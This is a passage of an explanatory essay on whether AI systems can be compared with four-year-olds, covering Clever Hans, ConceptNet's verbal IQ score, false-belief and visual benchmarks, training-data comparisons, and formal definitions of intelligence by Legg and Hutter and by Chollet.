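Most of these experiments involve circular reasoning. They count a judge as wrong whenever the judge disagrees with a test, but psychologists first accepted such tests partly because the results agreed with teachers' judgements. If judges and tests shared a prejudice, for instance in favour of children who speak like the examiner, it would raise the correlation between them without making the judges more accurate.

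The best reply is to check whether the judgements predict something that is neither a judgement nor a test. The Berkeley ratings correlated at 0.46 with how much education the children had completed by age 32. When researchers used the ratings and IQ at age four together to predict education, the ratings accounted for nearly all of the predictive power. The same thing happened with IQ at age eleven. So the teachers had noticed something that the early tests did not fully measure and that made a difference decades later.

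This result rests on fewer than eighty people, and once researchers controlled for family background, looks and personality, the link between the ratings and education narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The ratings also no longer improved the prediction of education when researchers used IQ at eighteen. A teacher may notice persistence as well as intelligence, and persistence helps people finish a degree. Education isn't fully independent of tests either, because American universities have long used them to choose students.

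Tests can be checked in the same way. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that scores on cognitive tests correlate at about 0.31 with job performance, well below the 0.51 that psychologists had often quoted. A correlation of that size is useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but an applicant with a lower score could easily do the job better than one with a higher score.

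Predicting outside outcomes therefore only partly removes the circularity. It can show that a judgement or test picks up something real and useful, but not that this is intelligence rather than, say, intelligence mixed with diligence. Somebody also has to choose the outcomes, and a Luo grandmother might not choose years of schooling.

For practical decisions, it seems sensible to use both tests and people's judgements. *On the usefulness of testing intelligence* (2025) defends tests against proposals to replace them with unstandardised methods, and recommends combining them with other valid information by rules fixed in advance. The Berkeley figures support using both, since the teachers' judgements and the test together predicted later IQ better than either did alone.

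### Clever Hans

These judges were all assessing people, but in the early 1900s many observers in Berlin judged a horse in the same way. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolmaster, had spent years teaching his horse Hans as he would have taught a child. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he appeared to add, work with fractions, tell the date and spell out words using a numbered alphabet. Von Osten charged no admission and let strangers ask the questions. In 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo found no sign of trickery.

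Oskar Pfungst, a student of the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then examined Hans more closely and published the results in 1907. He worked in a tent, away from spectators, and used several questioners to rule out secret signals from von Osten. Hans still answered correctly. Pfungst next varied whether the questioner knew the answer. For example, he showed Hans a card with a number on it that the questioner had not seen, or had two people each whisper a number to the horse, so that neither knew the sum. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer, but was right less than about one time in ten when nobody present knew it. He also failed when large blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner.

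Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking a question, they leaned forward a little to look at the hoof, and Hans began tapping. When the horse reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads rose very slightly, and he stopped. Hardly any of them knew they were doing this. To test the explanation, Pfungst took the horse's place. He asked people to think of a number, tapped with his hand until he saw the head movement, and usually stopped at the right number. He could also make Hans give wrong answers by moving his own head at the wrong time.

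In lens-model terms, the observers relied on a cue that is highly valid in people. A child who taps out the right answers to dozens of sums can almost certainly add. That validity depends on how children normally arrive at their answers, and it was lost when the answers came from the questioner's head movements. More observers would not have helped, because they would all have trusted the same cue. People risk the same mistake when they judge a machine by how well it talks.

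A definition would not have exposed the error. If someone had defined arithmetical ability as giving correct answers to sums, Hans would have met it in front of the commission. A better definition might have required him to work out the answer from the numbers in the question, but most of his admirers already believed he did. To expose the error, Pfungst needed a rival explanation and a situation in which the two explanations predicted different answers.

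The experiment relied on the assumption that a horse that can add doesn't need the questioner to know the sum. Von Osten's supporters could accept this without defining arithmetic or intelligence, so the experiment could count against their view. It did not settle whether Hans was clever. He had learned to read movements so small that the people making them were unaware of them, and whether that counts as intelligence depends on what one means by the word.

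## AI systems on tests made for young children

In 2013 researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago reported that a computer system had scored like an average four-year-old on a verbal IQ test. An IQ test seems a better way to compare a machine with a child than the questions Clever Hans's admirers made up, because its questions are fixed in advance and there are records of how children of each age answer them.

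### A database takes an IQ test

In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2017), Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave ConceptNet 4 the verbal part of the WPPSI-III, a test for children between about four and seven. ConceptNet 4 is a database of everyday facts that members of the public typed in over the web. Each entry joins two concepts by one of about twenty relations, so "a fawn is a deer" becomes (fawn, IsA, deer).

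The test's real questions are secret, so the table shows similar ones that the researchers made up, one for each type. It also gives ConceptNet's score on the real questions of each type, with ConceptNet scored as a child who had just turned four. The average child scores 10 on each type, and about two thirds of children score between 7 and 13.

| Subtest | Example | Strict score | Relaxed score |
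|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 | 14 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ___ | 13 | 19 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 | 11 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 | 7 |

ConceptNet could not hear a question and answer aloud as a child does, so the researchers wrote a program to turn each question into a database query. Given "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", the program removed "why" and reduced the rest to two concepts, "put sunscreen" and "summer". It then used a large table, computed from the database, that gave a score for how strongly each concept goes with each possible answer. The program added up the scores for the question's concepts, kept only the kinds of answer that suit a "why", and returned the answer with the highest total.

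With invented numbers, the question "Why do we have refrigerators in our kitchens?" works like this:

| | Used for storing food | Used for cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.3 | 0.9 |

ConceptNet did answer that refrigerators are for storing food. To the sunscreen question it answered "used for box".

Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers using the test's manual. Under strict scoring he counted only the answer with the highest total, and under relaxed scoring he counted the best of the top five. The two scores differed greatly only for Similarities, where the relaxed score was 19, the highest a child can get.

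The usual verbal IQ is based on the sum of the scores for Information, Word Reasoning and Vocabulary. With strict scoring against the norms for four-year-olds, ConceptNet's scores were 10 + 7 + 13 = 30, which is average and gives a verbal IQ of 100. The same answers gave an IQ of 88 by the norms for five-year-olds and 72 by those for seven-year-olds. In Binet's terms, ConceptNet had a verbal mental age of about four.

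But the rules let an examiner replace one of those three subtests with Similarities or Comprehension. ConceptNet's scores on Information, Vocabulary and Similarities add up to 36, which puts it at the 79th percentile for four-year-olds, an IQ of about 112. Its scores on Information, Word Reasoning and Comprehension add up to 24, which puts it at the 21st percentile, an IQ of about 88. An examiner could have reported either result without breaking the rules.

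### What the score left out

Comprehension, the subtest that psychologists most associate with common sense, was one of ConceptNet's two weakest. The system also made mistakes that are hard to imagine a child making. One of the researchers' own riddles described an animal that has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa, and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's first answer was "dog", followed by "farm", "creature", "home" and "cat".

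This is probably because the program adds up associations, so a word with many loose links to the clues can outscore the one word that fits them all. A child who hears that the animal is a big cat, by contrast, stops considering dogs.

Ohlsson and colleagues concluded that their result did not show that ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They offered the test as a way to compare AI systems and track progress. That seems the right use for it, and there are several reasons not to read more into the score.

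The researchers gave ConceptNet only the verbal half of the test. The other half uses drawings, puzzles and memory tasks, and a database cannot draw or put a puzzle together. ConceptNet's average score therefore covers only the part of the test that a machine of its kind could attempt. On the full test, it would not have outscored even a below-average four-year-old.

It is also unclear how much of the performance was due to ConceptNet. When the researchers first entered a question about the colour of the sky, the system correctly returned "blue". They later found that it returned "blue" for almost everything, so they wrote a special routine for questions about colour. "What is made out of wood?" produced an answer about couples making out until the researchers removed the words "made out of". The programmers thus did some of the interpretation that a child has to do alone. They did settle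 their methods before using the real test, and their simple program may also have lost ConceptNet some points. It treated "saw" in "What is a saw used for?" as a form of "see", and answered that eyes are for seeing.

An earlier trial shows how much results can depend on who writes the questions. In *An Approach to Evaluate AI Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2012) tested ConceptNet on 75 questions they had written themselves. It did quite well at Word Reasoning, which was later one of its weakest subtests on the real test. They had warned that their results might overstate the system's ability, because the same people had written both the questions and the method for answering them.

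### Whether a score means the same in a machine

Even with the whole test and no translation, the score might mean something different in a database from what it means in a child. Psychologists call the condition that rules this out measurement invariance. It holds when a test score means the same thing in the different groups that take the test. More exactly, for people with the same ability, the chance of giving a certain answer must not depend on which group they belong to:

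P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

Suppose boys and girls who are equally good at arithmetic take a test, and one question assumes they know the rules of football. If more boys than girls answer it correctly, the question violates the condition, because it partly measures knowledge of football.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that nobody should read a machine's score on a human test as they would a person's until somebody has checked that the test measures the same thing in both. In the vocabulary subtest, for example, children know words they have picked up from the people around them, so among children with similar homes, one who knows many words has probably learned quickly. ConceptNet's vocabulary depended on what volunteers had typed in. A score of 13 could therefore indicate something about how a child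 learns, but not about how ConceptNet learns, because it didn't learn words in that sense.

ConceptNet's score on Similarities fell from 19 to 13 under strict scoring when a new version with about five per cent more concepts replaced an earlier one. A drop of that size, two standard deviations, would be worrying in a child who had learned a little more about the world. In ConceptNet, the update had only changed which answer ranked first, since a correct one was usually still among the top five.

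Researchers have tested for invariance more formally with personality questionnaires. These often contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) summarises a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 language models. Scores on the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models, so a model that agreed with one kind of statement tended to agree with its opposite. A model's talkativeness score would then mostly show how readily it agrees with any statement.

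*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a similar failure on another personality test, even though the usual reliability statistics looked good. A machine's answers can therefore be consistent without measuring what the same answers measure in people.

These results do not carry over directly to tests of ability, because nobody can pass an arithmetic test by agreeing with everything. Strict invariance may also be too demanding a standard, since some surveys fail it even between countries. But researchers comparing countries can at least assume that people in both learned to talk in childhood and answer with the same kind of brain, and neither is true of an AI system.

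Some of the objections to the ConceptNet result no longer apply. Ohlsson and colleagues knew of no system that could reliably say why we wear sunscreen in summer, why it is bad to put a knife in your mouth, and what to do about a strange grown-up lying in the street, although an average eight-year-old could. Today's large language models easily answer all three questions as worded. The question of invariance remains, because these models learned from text in which people had already answered many such questions.

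### Whether models' abilities go together

If AI models' scores on different tasks rise and fall together, as people's do, a few tests might be enough to judge a model's general ability. Researchers have looked for this pattern by treating each model as one person taking a set of tests. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) compared 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, accounted for most of the differences. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found that the scores of 591 models on 12 tests correlated positively, and that a strong general factor, much like Spearman's g, summarised the correlations. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor.

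That last result suggests that a general factor among models may largely reflect how much their developers spent. Developers who can afford a larger model can usually afford more training data too, and more of both improves performance on nearly everything. Public collections of models also contain many variants of the same few originals, so 591 models provide much less independent evidence than 591 people. Thomson used dice to show that such a factor can appear without any single ability behind it.

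A general factor among models would not make it safe to compare them with children anyway. Suppose that three models name pictures and retell stories, and a child of four does the same:

| | Naming pictures | Retelling stories |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Model C | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Child | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Among the models, the two scores have a correlation of more than 0.99, and both tasks rank the models in the same order. But the child scores the same as model B at naming pictures and more than twice as high at retelling stories. Factors like Ilić and Gignac's describe how models differ from one another, so comparing models with children requires giving children the same tasks.

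### False beliefs

Many comparisons use a task that children begin to pass at about the age of four. In its best-known form, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. Most adults say the basket, because Sally does not know that Anne has moved the marble. Younger children usually say the box, where the marble is. Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined 178 studies in 2001 and found that children get about half of such questions right at three years and eight months, and do better after that.

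In a study published in its final form in 2024, Michal Kosinski tested language models on forty new tasks of this kind that he had written. Each task had eight versions, and a model had to get all eight right to pass. In some versions the character's belief was true, for instance because she had watched the object being moved. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, and models from a few months earlier passed 20 per cent. Kosinski compared GPT-4 with six-year-olds using other researchers' results, which came from different stories. Children do not normally have to pass eight versions of each story, so the models' test was harder in this respect.

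Tomer Ullman (2023) made small changes to stories that a slightly older model, GPT-3.5, had answered correctly. In one of the originals, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn without having looked inside, and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic, so that Sam could see the popcorn. The model still answered that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate.

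The model might work out what Sam believes from what Sam has seen, or it might repeat the usual ending of a familiar kind of story. Both explanations predict the right answer to the original test, but they predict different answers when the bag is transparent. Pfungst tested Clever Hans in the same way. In the 2023 paper "Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?", Natalie Shapira and colleagues tried a wider range of social-reasoning tasks and altered versions, and found that models had some ability but that it was not robust.

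Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. This makes sense for studying how a model reaches its answers, since one well-chosen failure can rule out an explanation that fits many ordinary successes. It is less convincing for comparing models with children. A four-year-old might also fail the altered story, because she doesn't know the word "transparent" or has lost track of who saw what. Researchers should test children on the altered stories before counting the failure against the model.

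Ullman and Kosinski tested different models, so their results are compatible. A model that always gave the usual ending would have failed Kosinski's true-belief versions, but GPT-4 passed them in most of his tasks. In another study from 2023, Max van Duijn and colleagues gave harder social-reasoning tests to eleven models and to children aged seven to ten. The best models, all from OpenAI's GPT family, often did better than the children. So on written stories about what other people think, models had largely caught up with four-year-olds by 2023, although models still failed some altered stories. Four-year-olds also have to notice what real people have and have not seen, and written stories don't test that.

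### Finding out what causes what

In experiments on causal learning, a child sees a box that lights up when certain blocks, called "blickets", are on top of it, and has to work out which blocks are blickets. The box can follow different kinds of rule, such as lighting up for any blicket or only for two blickets together.

Suppose there are three blocks, A, B and C. None of them lights the box alone, but A and B together do. Someone who considers only the one-blicket rule cannot explain this result, but someone who considers the two-blicket rule can conclude that A and B are both blickets, and that trying C with A will show whether C is one too. Psychologists call a belief about which kind of rule applies an "overhypothesis". Christopher Lucas and colleagues (2014) found that four- and five-year-olds accepted the two-blicket rule from the evidence more readily than adults did, probably because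 the adults had learned that most machines do not work that way.

Eliza Kosoy and colleagues (2023) built a computer simulation of the box so that AI systems could try the same kind of problem. They could change the rule between rounds and see whether a system carried over what it had learned. Many of the leading methods of the time had trouble with this. Those systems are several years older than today's, so the result is out of date. The design is still good, because anyone can invent a new rule for the box, and a system cannot look up the answer.

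### Visual analogies

Picture puzzles can also test whether someone can apply a rule to something new. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) showed children, adults and AI models an everyday object before and after a change. The object might turn red, double in size, rotate, flip over or become three objects. Participants had to say what kind of change had happened, then exactly what the change was, and then pick the picture that showed the same change in a different object. Guessing would give the right picture a third of the time.

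The 42 children were between three and five, with an average age of just over four, and each did ten puzzles. The models included GPT-4V and o1, both from OpenAI. They were good at the first step, naming the kind of change, and beat the children at it when an object rotated or changed colour. They got worse with each step after that, while the children could usually describe a change and then apply it. The best model, o1, still did worse than the children when the change was a reflection or a change in number. The models often chose the wrong picture even when they were told the correct rule.

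Two smaller models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, also reported a change every time nothing had changed. The researchers would have missed this error if they had asked only about real changes.

The experiment was fairer than most because children and models did the same puzzles under nearly the same conditions. The researchers reworded the verbal questions so that three-year-olds could follow them, and checked that the new wording did not help the models. The verbal questions themselves helped the children, since another twenty who saw only the final step did worse. A four-year-old's apparent ability therefore depends partly on how the experimenter asks, as a machine's does.

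Each child saw only two puzzles of each type, which makes 84 answers per type. Children who failed the practice puzzle three times could not take part, so the comparison is with four-year-olds who understood the instructions. The model o1 tended to go wrong on the same puzzles as the children and on those where adults took longest. This is weak evidence that the puzzles make similar demands on children and machines, which measurement invariance would require.

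### Basic vision in 2026

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 388 questions drawn from books and tests for children under twelve. The questions need little language. They include following one line through a tangle, finding the piece that fits a gap, and counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Sixteen adults scored 94.1 per cent on average. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2.

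Chen and colleagues suggest that the models make mistakes because they turn pictures into words. A person follows a line through a crossing by keeping their eyes on it, while a model writes a description such as "it curves down and runs along the bottom". That description fits both lines at the crossing, so the model can end up following the wrong one.

The comparison with children is much weaker than the one with adults. Twenty children at each of the ages three, six, ten and twelve, all from one school, answered 20 of the questions in a single lesson. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points, or about four questions, below the six-year-olds. The study did not include four-year-olds, so it doesn't show whether the best model would score above or below them.

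Gemini 3 Pro got about half of the full test wrong but did better than the average three-year-old on the short one, so the three-year-olds can hardly have found the short test easy. Yet Chen and colleagues write that models fail at tasks which even three-year-olds solve effortlessly, and the technology site The Decoder repeated the idea in its headline, *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

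Models improved quickly after that. NVIDIA lists a score of 85.7 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when the model can write and run short programs to examine the picture. If the short test and the full one are about equally hard, that score is well above the six-year-olds' and not far below the adults'. It warrants caution because it came from a partner of NVIDIA rather than an independent tester, Moonshot employees helped write BabyVision, and the test's questions and answers are public.

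*ResVision* (2026) gives a clearer idea of where the improvement comes from. It describes a method that resizes pictures and lets a model inspect parts of them while keeping the whole picture in view. The table shows the average scores of four models with and without the method, alongside the adults' scores and Gemini 3 Pro's earlier scores.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | Four models, no help | Four models, with ResVision |
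|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 92.3 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 78.1 |
| Visual patterns | 97.8 | 53.9 | 64.1 | 90.4 |
| Space and depth | 94.7 | 53.7 | 39.7 | 68.1 |
| Following lines and paths | 94.6 | 43.4 | 40.0 | 50.7 |

The four models averaged about 44 per cent without help and about 72 per cent with it, when each question type is weighted by its number of questions. The models stayed the same, so much of the earlier failure seems to have come from how they received the picture rather than from a lack of intelligence. Scores improved least on following lines, so poor access to the picture does not explain all of the failures.

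People may disagree about whether such help is fair. A child gets no software, but she can lean closer or run a finger along a line, and nobody would forbid that. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, it seems reasonable to allow it similar help, as long as the help contains no part of the answer. The programmers who translated questions for ConceptNet came closer to supplying part of the answer.

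AI systems that catch up with people on one test can still be far behind on others. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents 85 visual questions that require looking at a picture repeatedly, for example to count the separate shapes in it. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, answered 9 correctly, and Claude Fable 5 answered 3. Three people averaged 96 per cent. GPT-5.5 still got 2 right when the researchers withheld the pictures, so seeing them added only 7 correct answers. No children took the test, so the results do not show whether a four-year-old would beat the models, but they do show that the models were still far behind human adults at some visual tasks in 2026.

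Researchers design tests like these to find weaknesses, which helps people improve models. But a test made up of tasks models are bad at can't settle who is smarter overall, and neither can a general-knowledge quiz. To find out whether a model dominates four-year-olds, researchers would have to give both a broad set of tasks chosen without regard to who would win. A complete preschool IQ test, including the drawing and the puzzles, would be a reasonable start.

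### How much experience each has had

All these experiments compare what children and machines can do now. Many people who doubt that machines are as smart as children are thinking instead of how little experience a child needs in order to learn. Benson-Tilsen proposed efficient learning as his test for this reason.

Language models are trained on far more words than a young child hears. Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families in the 1980s and estimated that children had heard between about 13 million and 45 million words by the age of four, depending on the family. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. That is more than 350,000 times as many as a child who has heard 30 million. In 2023, when models had less training data, Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, estimated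 that they received between ten thousand and a hundred thousand times as many words as a child.

But a child also sees. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a rough calculation in 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, that makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

which was about fifty times as much as all the text used to train the largest language models of the time. By this count the child is the one who needs more data. The figure for the optic nerve is uncertain, though, and bytes from the eye are not worth the same as bytes of text. An hour of looking at the same bedroom wall adds up to 72 billion bytes and teaches a child almost nothing.

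The comparison of word totals has its own problem, because the child and the model did not learn the same things. Llama 3 also learned some chemistry, law and programming from its trillions of words. A fairer comparison would count the words a model needs before it can do what a four-year-old does. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, allowed entrants to train models on at most 100 million words. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish retelling of a story in WIRED, reports that such models learned the grammar of a language from about as much text as a ten-year-old has met. If 100 million words were enough for a four-year-old's grammar, the model would need roughly three times as many words as the child, not 350,000 times as many.

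The same story reports that models have done much worse at learning about the physical world from a child's experience. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes training models on about a thousand hours of video from cameras that small children wore on their heads. That is only a sixteenth of a four-year-old's waking life, and the models learned less from this messy footage than from tidy collections of pictures. The models also could not choose where to look or pick anything up. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the child's advantage comes from a better way of learning and how much from being able to act.

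If "smarter than a four-year-old" means being able to do more now, a machine can qualify even if it needed far more data than a child to learn. Slow learning does not make the learner less able. If two interpreters speak equally good Portuguese, a client has no reason to prefer the one who learned it in two years to the one who took twenty.

The reply is right about present ability, but the amount of training still affects how we should interpret a test result. The more text a model has processed, the more likely it is that the text included something close to the question, so a right answer is weaker evidence that the model worked it out. Altered stories and newly invented rules therefore give stronger evidence of reasoning than familiar puzzles do.

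Learning speed also matters if the claim is about what the learner will be able to do next. François Chollet has built a formal definition of intelligence around this idea. One can test learning speed directly by teaching a child and a model the same new game and counting the examples each needs. The model may need only one, despite its slow training. But a four-year-old can usually still play the game the next day, whereas what the model learns in a conversation usually does not change the model itself and is lost unless someone saves it or retrains the model.

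## Formal definitions applied to a child and a machine

Several researchers have tried to define intelligence precisely enough to compare any two things, including a child and a program. If one of these definitions worked, it would satisfy people who say intelligence must be defined first. To settle whether a program is smarter than a four-year-old, a definition has to rank the two, and people need some reason to trust the ranking.

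### Reward in every possible environment

The most ambitious attempt comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared many earlier definitions and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which is anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far. It could be a program or a human pressing buttons on a keyboard.
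- μ is an environment. At each step it sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Chess with a reward for winning is one environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer.
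- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits these numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

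Legg and Hutter care about the average because a stupid choice can turn out well. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Whoever says yes gets the note, but anyone who says yes to the thirteenth gets shot. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no then and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

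Not everyone accepts the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to simplicity as a reason for these weights. The weights matter a great deal when a child and a program are good at different things. Suppose there are only three environments, and two reference machines that assign them different complexities:

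| Environment | Child's reward | Program's reward | Complexity on machine A | Complexity on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 6 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6 | 2 |

On machine A the weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. The child scores 0.5/4 + 0.6/16 + 0.8/64 = 0.175, and the program scores 0.245, so the program is more intelligent. On machine B the first and third weights change places. The child now scores 0.245 and the program 0.058.

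Changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other, so mathematicians usually don't worry much about which machine they choose. In this example the limit is 4 bits. A change of that size hardly matters for something with a complexity of a million bits, but it can multiply or divide a weight by 16, which is easily enough to reverse a ranking.

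### Can the choice of machine be made fairly?

Hutter later helped to show how serious this problem is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and any other brings none. Some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999. If a child happens to press the right button first and a program doesn't, the child scores more than 0.999 and the program less than 0.001, whatever either would do in every other environment. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as you like, given the right reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

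They also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. An adult and a four-year-old, for example, will sooner or later act differently in the same situation, and some environment rewards what the child did and punishes anything else. People agree that the adult is smarter because they leave out such perverse environments. A measure that includes every environment can rank the adult higher only through the weight it gives each one.

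Legg and Hutter had partly foreseen the problem. They suggested using only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for picking out the natural ones. One idea is to allow only machines that can imitate a trusted machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs, but somebody would still have to choose the trusted machine.

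The 2007 reply works best when one agent is much more capable than the other in most ordinary environments. It is much harder to apply to the case people argue about, in which a child and a program each do better than the other in many of those environments.

### A test the child might lose

Even if everyone agreed on the machine, nobody could compute the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter do not regard this as a fault in a definition. Mathematicians keep their exact definition of a random sequence even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random.

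The score can still be estimated. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, trying the agent in each, and weighting each result by the environment's complexity. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) sets out to build a practical test by approximating the definition.

A four-year-old could take a test like this with two buttons and a screen. Suppose one of the games rewards the player only for changing moves from one round to the next, and each game lasts a thousand rounds. A program of a few lines could keep a table of which moves were rewarded after each pair of previous moves. It would soon learn to alternate and keep doing so. The child might spot the pattern sooner but would probably get bored and start pressing buttons at random, so the program could easily win over many such games.

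Legg and Hutter accept that the human brain is quite specialised for processing sensory input, and that people might not score very highly on their measure compared with some learning algorithms. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. It gives an environment with a complexity of 100 bits a weight of less than one part in 10²⁹, and a nursery school would surely take far more than 100 bits to describe.

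If the table-keeping program beat the child, almost everyone would say that the test gave too little weight to what the child is good at, rather than that the program was smarter.

### Efficiency in learning

The French computer scientist François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that measuring performance is a mistake, because developers can give a machine any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well must have used a general ability to learn it, and we can fairly call that person intelligent. We can't infer the same about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because programmers gave it its skill.

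Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out some details, his measure for a single task is

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over a range of tasks. The difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what the learner has been shown. Someone who learns a lot from little scores highly.

This definition can reverse a ranking that nearly everyone accepts. Suppose that a four-year-old and her father learn a card game, and that generalising is equally difficult for both. The father starts with 12 units of relevant knowledge and reaches a skill of 0.9 after 3 units of experience, so his efficiency is 0.9/(12 + 3) = 0.06. His daughter starts with 4 units of knowledge and reaches 0.8 after 6 units of experience, so hers is 0.8/(4 + 6) = 0.08. She is therefore more intelligent than her father under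 this definition, at least for this game.

That is close to what Benson-Tilsen meant when he said that children already have almost all of "the intelligence juice". Legg and Hutter also say that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on the time scale. An adult can deal with more problems immediately, but Legg and Hutter attribute much of that advantage to experience.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply to a language model. Only knowledge and experience that bear on the task count, so text about contract law would not count against a model learning a card game. Comparing how many words a child and a model have encountered is therefore not enough. Nobody knows how much of the model's training bears on the game, or how much of what a four-year-old has inherited through evolution or learned from experience does. The exact definition also cannot be computed because, like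 Legg and Hutter's, it depends on the lengths of the shortest possible programs.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's practical answer was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that assume only things young children grasp, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to move the largest object until it touches a wall. Since the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, knowing one answer is little help with the next.

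Leading models now solve nearly all the puzzles of the original kind. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but at release the best score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent.

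A score in games like these can also depend on the set-up. A model might score 60 per cent in the same set-up used for every company's models, but nearly 100 per cent in one with features its developer designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

The lower score would be better for comparing companies' models, and the higher one would show what the developer's whole system can do. But the higher score wouldn't necessarily mean more intelligence by Chollet's definition, which treats knowledge that engineers build in as prior knowledge. How much it should count here is debatable, because a general method for keeping track of a long game contains less of the solution than a hint about the game's rules would.

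Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also do not give a value for Chollet's formula, because they do not measure how much useful knowledge a system had at the start. A model trained on thousands of similar games could get the same score as one trained on nothing like them, and the second would be much more intelligent by his definition. A perfect score for people also does not show how four-year-olds would do. Many of them might give up on a game with no instructions, and an adult watching might attribute that to impatience rather than low intelligence.

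### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, avoid the mathematics of shortest programs and start from human intelligence tests. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built up from a century of correlations between test scores. Each ability is worth 10 per cent, and an AI that gets full marks on all ten is an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

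| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
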